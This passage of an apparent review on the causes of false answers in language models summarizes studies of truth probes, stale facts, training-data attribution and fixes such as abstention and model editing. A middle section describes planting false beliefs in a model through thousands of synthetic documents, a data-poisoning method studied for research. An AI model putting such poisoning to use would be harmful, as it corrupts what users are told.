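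Besides affecting factual answers, making these neurons more active generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (that cats have feathers, for example), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, they may help explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not where its answer came from.

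The classifiers still did better than chance on earlier versions of the models, which developers had not yet tuned to answer questions. This suggests that the pattern forms in the first stage of training.

In September 2026 a second team, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They tested Gemma 3 4B, which was also in the first study, and a medical version of it.

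| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 4 to 70 billion weights | Two, with 4 billion weights each |
| Replies such as "I don't know" | Left out of the wrong answers | Counted as wrong answers |
| Accuracy with Gemma 3 4B: trivia | 77% | 71% |
| Accuracy with Gemma 3 4B: medicine, after training on trivia | 71% | 78% |
| Accuracy with Gemma 3 4B: web questions, after training on trivia | 71% | 65% |
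| What the intervention measured | Compliance | Share of correct answers |

Cavus and colleagues write that their detection results are better than the original ones, but the two studies use different measures. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original's is the difference in accuracy from random neurons. The accuracy figures in the table are more comparable, and they are broadly similar. Detection therefore seems to replicate, although the newer classifiers may partly have detected refusals, because the newer study counted "I don't know" as wrong.

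The evidence that these particular neurons are special is much weaker. The classifier selected 22 neurons for Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it left out. When neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to pick one of them arbitrarily. It often selected different neurons when retrained on resampled data, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

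Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. The medical model's share of correct answers fell by 0.9 percentage points. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered both scores too. Cavus and colleagues take the drops as support for the original causal claim, because the drops were statistically significant and switching off random neurons did not reproduce them. But if the selected neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the models more accurate, unless it also made them decline more questions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the intervention damaged the models' general abilities. They also did not repeat the compliance tests, so the original finding on compliance still rests on one study.

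### What truth probes detect

Earlier work with probes raised the hope that hidden states might reveal false answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's hidden states as it processed true and false statements, and Marks and Tegmark found a simple geometric pattern that separated the two.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, which uses "hallucination" for any error, including bad reasoning and bias. They found the signal was strongest at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With one version of Mistral 7B, moving the probe from the last word of the reply to the answer itself raised its AUROC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85.

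But Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task usually worked only on tasks that required similar skills. They concluded that models encode several kinds of truth rather than one. A probe trained on factual questions may therefore miss misreasoning. The team also trained probes that could predict whether a model would repeat the same wrong answer or give many different ones, which can help separate stored errors from guesses.

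Cheang and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for the high scores. If most errors in a test are unassociated, a probe can score well by detecting whether the model is recalling anything, even if it can't detect truth. Suppose a single probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. With Llama's mix of errors, its overall AUROC would be 0.89, which would hide its weakness on associated errors, which look most like correct answers.

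*Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe can learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model encodes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Tests of lie detection often don't help, because they may exclude sincere mistakes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, discards every question the model gets wrong when it has no incentive to lie.

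### Stale facts

A stale answer was correct when the model learned it, so it might look the same inside the model as an answer that is still correct. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They asked six models 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company, then compared the answers with a dated record. They call an answer "stale recall" if it names a past holder and "confabulation" if it names nobody on the record.

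A probe trained to tell these two kinds of error apart had an AUROC of 0.89–0.99, the most direct evidence that hidden states can help separate stale knowledge from fabrication. But the labels come from comparing answers with the record, not from tracing how the model produced them. One supposed confabulation named Slaven Bilić as coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva. He once coached Lokomotiv Moscow, so the model may have mixed up the two clubs instead of inventing a name.

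Another probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's training, with an AUROC of 0.83–0.95. Methods designed to detect uncertainty or falsehood averaged 0.49–0.57 on the same task. The comparison is partly unfair to these methods, because the unchanged facts also included some that the models got wrong. On average, the models were less certain of stale answers than of correct ones, although they were more certain of 31% of stale answers than of the typical correct answer.

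The second probe succeeds even though a model's weights can't contain news of a change that happened after its training, so the probe must rely on something that tends to accompany change. It could have learned that some posts change hands more often than others. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to pairs of models, choosing facts that had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. The model with the older cutoff got the higher score in 97.5–99.8% of comparisons. This suggests that the probe uses more than the question, but each model had a separately trained probe, so the scores were not on a common scale.

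When the researchers strengthened the hidden-state pattern that the probe associates with stale answers, the outdated name became less probable relative to the current one. The same happened for correct answers and confabulations. They conclude that the pattern reflects competition between several stored names rather than staleness itself. A model that has read about both Brandt and Keane might show such competition whichever of them is now the director. Removing the pattern changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2, so that model apparently did not use it when answering.

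### Planted falsehoods

The closest test for inherited errors uses falsehoods that researchers planted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied a truth probe that they had trained on general knowledge.

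For most of the planted claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Sutradhar and Roger, who also planted false facts, got a similar result with another method. Their measure of whether a model internally treats a statement as false was no higher for planted falsehoods than for true facts the model recalled honestly.

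But Slocum and colleagues could also make the truth probe misclassify the false claim without any training, by stating the claim convincingly in the prompt. The probe gave similar readings in both cases, even though trained models usually defended the claim when challenged and models that had only read it often abandoned it. The probe therefore can't show whether a falsehood came from the weights or the prompt. Identifying a retrieval failure still requires the replacement test.

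Slocum and colleagues ran a more demanding test, which looked for any difference between planted falsehoods and true facts. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The successes may not show that the model encoded the claims as false, because the artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probes may have picked up traces of those words.

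Ordinary inherited errors could look different from planted claims. A model picks up a common misconception during its main training, often alongside corrections, while planted claims come from thousands of consistent documents added at the end. The resemblance of ordinary inherited errors to true recall is still an inference from planted claims and from the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

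### When the answer is already known to be false

A signal that tracks recall rather than truth is poor at detecting falsehoods, but it can still help find their cause. If an investigator already knows that Brandt is not the director, a probe can help determine whether the model recalled her name or made it up.

The answer depends on both the probe and how common each kind of error is. Suppose a probe flags 90% of associated errors and 10% of unassociated ones. If 16% of all errors are associated, as in Llama's results, a flagged error has a 63% chance of being associated. For the most popular subjects, where 29% of errors were associated, the chance is 79%. A small local museum would probably be closer to the least popular group, where only about 1% of errors were associated and a flagged error would have only about an 8% chance of being associated.

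## Can a false answer be traced to particular training documents?

A probe may suggest that a model recalled Anna Brandt's name instead of inventing it, but it can't identify the text the name came from. Researchers look for that text with *training data attribution*, a group of methods that estimate which training documents led a model to produce an output.

### Three meanings of "source"

Someone who asks for the source of an answer may want the documents that contain its words, the documents that support its claim, or the documents that changed the model's output. These can be different documents. Suppose a model names Brandt as director of the Harwick Museum in 60 of 100 runs, and an investigator can retrain it as often as necessary, leaving out different text each time. The results might look like this:

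| Text left out | Contains "Anna Brandt, director of the Harwick Museum" | Supports the claim | Runs that name Brandt after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 40 copies of the mistaken newspaper article | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| All 40 copies | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| A correction that quotes the mistake | Yes | No | 64 |
| A profile with the words "Brandt runs the Harwick" | No | Yes | 57 |
| 200 reports on exhibitions that Brandt organised as deputy | No | No | 41 |

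A search for the exact words finds the copies and the correction but misses the profile. Removing one copy changes nothing because the other 39 are still enough to produce the false answer. The exhibition reports contain no mistake, but they strengthen the association between Brandt and the museum. Only the last column uses the counterfactual test.

### Searching the training text

The simplest method is to search the training text for the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all their training text. The training text for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

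OLMoTrace is fast because its developers built a sorted index of the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the words that follow it, so identical phrases sit next to each other. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of an answer, the software looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in the list. The longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries. The software repeats this for every word in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

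The tool then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores them by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

A match proves that the phrase was in the training text, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the output or supports it. The phrase may be common, or the document may quote it to correct it. An AI judge rated about 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the question and answer.

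Finding no match proves less than finding one. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and a match can't continue past the end of a sentence. The tool may also filter out a short match, such as a name.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) used text search to sort false statements by possible origin. They define a hallucination as a statement that conflicts with established knowledge or with the context the user provided. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data. In a Type B error, the training data contained the false statement, or the model took a fact out of context. In a Type C error, the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

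The results varied by subject. When models wrote programs that relied on non-existent software packages, the package names were often in the training data (Type B). When they named the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the data (Type A). But the types describe only what a model could have learned, and they can overlap because training text may contain both the truth and the error. A package name in the training data is also weak evidence that the data contained a factual mistake, since a programmer may have used the name for a private file.

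### How influence functions work

Retraining a large model without each suspect document is too expensive, so researchers use *influence functions*, which estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training document, and q is a question together with the answer under investigation.
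- L is the *loss*, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability.
- ∇L is the *gradient*, a list with one number for each weight that shows how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases.
- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that multiplying it by the second gives a single score.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

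If the gradients of q and z point in similar directions, training on z tends to make the answer in q more probable. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training text, which constrains some weights more than others.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient is (1, 1) for the question and answer, (3, 0) for document A and (0, 1) for document B. Without the Hessian, A scores 3 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the inverse Hessian multiplies the first component of each document's gradient by 0.1 and the second by 2, so A scores 0.3 and B scores 2. The ranking reverses because other documents constrain the first weight more tightly than the second. Dividing a document's score by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the answer's loss if that document were removed.

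The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this assumption is usually false for neural networks, and that the standard corrections change what the formula estimates. Retraining is also partly random, so even the true effect of removing one document is hard to determine. An estimate for one document can also miss the effect of a group, such as the 40 copies of the newspaper article.

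Large models require further approximations because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 quintillion entries for a model with eight billion weights. A method called EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with much smaller tables. Another, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from those. Even compressed, the gradients for one training set took up 87 terabytes.

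### Do the most influential documents state the answer?

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used it to trace 5,415 facts in a model with eight billion parameters, across all 365 million passages of its training text, and compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, which matches texts by meaning.

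The researchers checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that supported the fact. For a second measure, called *tail-patch*, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage the method had picked out and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|
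| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The passages that most affect the model therefore often don't state the fact. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences retrieved by TrackStar had a larger effect (+0.90%) than sentences the dataset listed as stating the fact (+0.52%).

Tail-patch measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the training data. If a model has already learned a fact well, another passage containing it may change little. The measure also favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by their gradients in the finished model, because those gradients largely determine the effect of one more training step.

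Many of TrackStar's top passages matched only part of the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. The same kind of guess could produce a false answer.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics questions. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 questions of each kind. Ranking all the training text for one question would have taken about as much computation as training the model, so they ranked a sample of five million documents. They then looked for the answer in the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample.

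| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. The sample may also have omitted a document that states the answer.

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a method. The top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating the slope of a line on 16 of 20 slope questions for the smaller model and on all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others. The sample contained documents with answers to individual steps of many arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank highly. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents instead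 of looking up answers.

This suggests that when a model misreasons, its wrong conclusion will seldom come from a document that states it. If a model miscalculates Joseph Keane's five-year term, the relevant documents may be thousands of correct examples of adding years. But the researchers chose types of mathematics that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the study did not test whether mistakes have the same kind of origin.

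### Tests with a known source

Invented facts let researchers check attribution methods against a known source.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine models on them. For each article, they added paraphrases and an "anti-document", which had the same topic and style but lacked or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions. Given a model's answer, an attribution method had to find the article or a valid variant of it.

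The best of 11 existing search methods put a correct document in the top ten 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking program that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached 52.2%. It did best on plain questions, at 77.2%, and worst on indirectly worded ones, at 17.7%. However, they trained it on answers whose sources were already known, and an investigator of an ordinary chatbot rarely has such examples. The researchers also caution that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the answer.

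Tracing gets harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model with four billion weights a set of invented facts and varied how many documents expressed each one. With one document per fact, the gradient method EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, 45% of its top 50 results were correct. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. A widely copied error may therefore be harder to trace with these methods than a rare one, even though more documents contain it. BM25 did well throughout, but the invented facts included distinctive words that made keyword search easy.

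The standard methods fail partly because the gradient they use shrinks when the model predicts a word confidently. If the model gives the word that states the fact a probability of 99%, that word's gradient is 1% of its size under the alternative measure that Yu and colleagues recommend. The standard methods then average this weak signal with the rest of the document. Using the alternative measure and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case, the true source moved from 582nd out of 1,000 to first.

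In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a finished model, one to make a given output more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then compare how well the two copies predict each training passage and treat the passages with the largest differences as the most influential.

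They tested this on small models with a version of tail-patch that counts changes in either direction. For 25 outputs from a model trained on Wikipedia text, a training step on the method's top ten passages changed the output's probability by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for ten random passages.

TrackStar did no better than chance here, although it easily beat BM25 in Chang and colleagues' test. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models and left out a correction that adapts TrackStar to the questions. The ranking of methods seems to depend heavily on the model and the test. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model on literary texts without the passages each method had picked. Removing the passages picked by their own method harmed the model's predictions most, but this check covered only four outputs.

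### Removing documents and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on facts by retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. The full model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well. The filtered model failed on 261 of these.

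Removing the sentences had changed the answer for those 261 facts, so a good attribution method should find such sentences. For each of the three methods, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences named only one half. This scoring is strict, because the researchers had also removed many sentences that named only one half, and some of those may have helped the model learn the fact.

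In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion weights. OLMo's developers had saved copies of the larger model during training, so the researchers could go back to an early copy, replace some of the documents that came next and repeat that stretch of training. For the smaller model, the researchers made their own copies. They targeted facts that the models had first learned in that stretch.

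When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a targeted fact, the models became less accurate on the targeted facts but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would. To stop the models from learning these facts, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17–44% of the text. Neither change had much effect on accuracy for other facts. The models may have learned the targeted facts partly from earlier text or from chains of related documents.

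The same study gives some support to ordinary search. When the researchers replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highly for a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. A search can therefore find a group of documents that matters, even if it can't show which document in the group made the difference. Identical training runs gave slightly different results, so the researchers repeated each one several times.

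Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and replaced nearly all names in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". For a model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy on factual questions asked without supporting text fell from 34.7% to 3.9%. This is weaker evidence about where facts come from, because the procedure also replaces names in the questions. A model can't give the birthplace of "PERSON184" even if it has stored where the real person was born.

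Translations also complicate tracing, because a fact removed in one language may survive in another. Ruis and colleagues found some answers to English questions in influential Spanish or Portuguese documents. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) sets up a direct test by removing facts, at three levels of thoroughness, from the Persian text used to train a model that already knows English.

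### Tracing false answers

An inherited error or a stale answer should have at least one training document that states or implies it, but a fabrication has none. If a model invents the name of a museum director, it may draw on thousands of documents about museums, directors and people with similar names. The singleton rate can predict how often a model will invent such facts, but not which documents will shape a particular invention.

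Most attribution research concerns true answers. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the answer. Many of the answers turned out to be true, so this percentage is not a rate of inherited error. The model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, for example, while the answer key listed only "comedian".

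Most of the other influential passages for the wrong answers matched only part of the question or answer. In one case, the model said that the word "Présent" was English, when the expected answer was French. One of the most influential passages was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" in several forms. The page contains no claim about the word "Présent", and it probably influenced the answer by making "English" a more likely reply to any question about language. The mistake therefore fits fabrication better than inherited error.

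Ravichander and colleagues also studied false outputs, but only by searching for text. The model got half of Ruis and colleagues' factual questions wrong, but the 55% and 30% figures combine those questions with the ones it got right. None of these studies removed the documents behind a false answer and retrained the model to see whether the error went away. A convincing test would do this several times, removing all copies of the documents together, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of similar documents at random.

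Until someone runs that test, a failed search is only moderate evidence of fabrication. Suppose an investigator thinks fabrication and inherited error are equally likely, and uses a method that finds a supporting document for half of inherited errors and, by coincidence, for 5% of fabrications. If the method finds a document, the probability of inherited error rises to 91%. If it finds none, the probability of fabrication rises only to 66%. If the method instead found documents for 85% of inherited errors, a failed search would raise the probability of fabrication to 86%. TrackStar found supporting passages for about 50% of true facts and BM25 for about 85%, but their success rates on inherited errors could be quite different.

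An investigator who knows the right answer can also ask which documents favoured "Brandt" over "Keane". Sindlinger and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by subtracting a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The subtraction changed the ranking of documents for some points of grammar, but for facts the ranking was much the same as with the ordinary score. Reversing the subtraction would suit tracing a false answer, but the study did not try it.

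### When the training data is closed

Most companies with leading chatbots publish neither their training text nor their models' weights, so outsiders can't search the text, retrain the model or calculate a document's influence on an answer. The companies could do all of this themselves, and Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any model if the operator has its full training data.

Full access doesn't remove every difficulty. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that attribution after the fact becomes unstable when the data and goals change between stages of training. It proposes training a model from the start to report where its information came from, but this approach can't help with existing models.

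Outsiders can search public archives such as Common Crawl, the likely source of the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A match shows only that the text was available, because the company that trained the model may have filtered it out. If the search finds nothing, the false answer could still have come from a licensed book or a private dataset.

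## Do different causes need different fixes?

Tracing a false answer to its cause takes time, and may be impossible without the training data. It is worth doing only if knowing the cause leads to a better fix. Researchers can test this by applying one fix to several kinds of error and comparing how often it works on each.

### One fix, several kinds of error

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the results for semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects, and confabulations, which persist however the question is reworded.

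Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged and a larger share of the semantic illusions.

Part of this gap follows from how the labels are defined. A semantic illusion is a question the model can sometimes get right, so almost any change to how it answers has some chance of helping. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This shows that the methods did not just repeat the labelling test, but semantic illusions may still be easier to fix whatever method is used.

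The 20% figure is more surprising. A model that lacks a fact needs outside knowledge, yet about four in five flagged confabulations remained after it was added. Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact, so choosing the right type of fix is only a first step.

Cheang and colleagues tested a different fix, training Llama 3 8B to refuse questions. They separated its errors into associated ones, which draw on a stored association with the subject of the question, and unassociated ones, which depend little on the subject. They trained the model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 others it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously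 answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the questions that had produced that kind of error.

If these rates applied to all 12,293 of the study's questions, training on unassociated errors would reduce the share of wrong answers from 71% to 49% among the questions the model still answers. Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, would grow from 16% of errors to 43%.

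Both studies used small models and short factual questions, so neither tested long answers, retrieval failures or misreasoning. Larger models could have a different mix of errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a smaller share of such models' errors may need outside knowledge to fix.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did include reasoning in *PRISM*. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version tuned to follow instructions and one they trained on worked mathematics problems.

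| Kind of error | Base model | Tuned on instructions | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |

Training on mathematics reduced mathematical errors by about 6 percentage points and made everything else much worse. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between abilities. But the model also became far worse at following instructions, which suggests that the narrow training damaged it generally. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question. None established, under matched conditions, that an intervention that improved a model's reasoning also made the model less reliable about facts.

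### Fabrication: training a model to abstain

If a model has no information about a subject, the obvious remedy is to teach it to say so, but instructions alone may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models at the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

Training a model to abstain works better than prompting it to. *KARL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for abstaining on questions beyond its knowledge. Compared with prompting, the method cut the rate of false answers on a set of factual questions by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy rose by 4.0% and 3.3%. Simpler rewards can push a model into what the paper calls an "abstention trap" early in training, when it gets so few questions right that declining brings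 more reward than learning to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the size of the reward also shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers.

Measuring how many correct answers are lost to abstention requires knowing which questions the model would have got right. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls a question "known" if the original model answered it correctly and "unknown" otherwise. Ideally, the trained model keeps answering the known questions and declines the unknown ones.

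This rule can mistake a recall failure for missing knowledge. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Joseph Keane directs the Harwick Museum but answers "Anna Brandt" when asked who the director is. The rule labels the question unknown, so training rewards the model for declining to answer, although a different prompt or more reasoning might have produced the right name. Simhi and colleagues recommend abstention or outside sources when the model lacks the fact, and prompting or changes to the model's hidden states when it has the fact.

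Abstention can also prevent errors other than fabrication. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a small model to abstain selectively on logic puzzles, where the risk is misreasoning. The method needs some sign that the answer may be wrong. Inherited errors and stale facts may give little sign, because a model can recall them much as it recalls true facts.

### Stale knowledge: search

A search can supply a fact that changed after training. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool, mostly using a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The questions were not specifically about recent changes, so the gain also includes facts the models had never learned or could not recall.

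Half of the 1,188 questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no proper answer. Search reduced how often models correctly declined to answer these questions by 12.8% in relative terms. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight models fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, so for them the benefit of search was much larger than the harm.

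Search can also stop a model from using knowledge it already has. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model was about six percentage points more accurate with no documents than with ordinary search results. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. The instructions told the model to answer only from the documents, and when given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The test without documents had to use different instructions, so the six-point gap is not an exact measure of the harm.

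Telling a model to trust documents more can replace one kind of error with another. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) compares prompts for questions that come with a passage. On one dataset, when a prompt made models rely more on the passage, errors caused by ignoring it fell from 16.4% to 12.2%. But wrong answers copied from the passage rose from 7.1% to 12.5%, which more than cancelled the gain. Telling a model to abstain doesn't reliably solve this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that such instructions failed in small models given passages that fluently supported a wrong answer.

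An investigator needs to know whether the error came from the model's memory or from its documents. If the model named Brandt because it ignored an accurate page, telling it to rely on documents should help. If it copied her name from an inaccurate page, the same instruction could make the error more common.

### Updated training and what it can damage

Developers can instead train a model on newer facts. However, in 2024 Gekhman and colleagues reported that as a model learned unfamiliar facts during *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller dataset), it began to miss questions it had previously answered correctly.

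*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it knew before training. Its accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unfamiliar facts caused the decline.

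Kaplan and colleagues conclude that when a model learns new facts, they interfere with old facts about similar subjects. They taught models invented facts about subjects with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, or random codes. The realistic names caused a loss of old facts that grew sharply with the number of new ones, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The codes caused almost no loss, even with a million new facts. Neither of the other explanations they tested would produce this difference. One is that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it a general habit of guessing, and the other is that new facts use up limited storage.

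The measured errors are therefore better described as lost or damaged knowledge than as invention. The study counted only questions the model had previously answered correctly, so it did not test whether fine-tuning also increases guessing about unknown subjects.

*Self-distillation* prevented most of the damage. The researchers first trained the model briefly on familiar facts and saved a copy. They then taught it the new facts while penalising it for giving probabilities that differed too much from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training. A developer who wants to change only the model's style could instead update just its attention layers. This preserved 93% accuracy on old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

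The damage was smaller with more typical training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions and responses lowered factual accuracy from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation on the same data raised it to 85.2%.

Evidence on simpler safeguards is mixed. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that repeating old facts during fine-tuning only partly prevented the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced the damage.

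These experiments mostly added facts about subjects that were new to the model. A stale fact is harder to fix because the new answer has to replace an old one. Extra training would also be the wrong fix for a recall failure, since it risks damaging other facts to add one the model has already stored.

### Inherited errors: correcting the data or the weights

The direct way to fix an inherited error is to correct the training text and retrain the model. But the falsehood may exist in many copies, and Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment showed that replacing the documents that state a fact may not stop a model from learning it. A developer who corrects only the articles that name Brandt as director may not remove the error.

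*Model editing* takes much less compute. It changes some of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods with 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. The benchmark, RippleEdits, checks whether each edit changes the related answers it should and leaves the others the same.

| Test after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
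|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact, using another name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Facts that follow logically from the new one | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Two-step questions, first type | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Two-step questions, second type | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Facts that the edit should not affect | 60% | 50% | 22% |

Even the better editing methods updated only about a quarter of the facts that follow from an edit, and wrongly changed 40–50% of the answers that should have stayed the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) explains that an edit can alter other facts about the same subject and seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents similarly.

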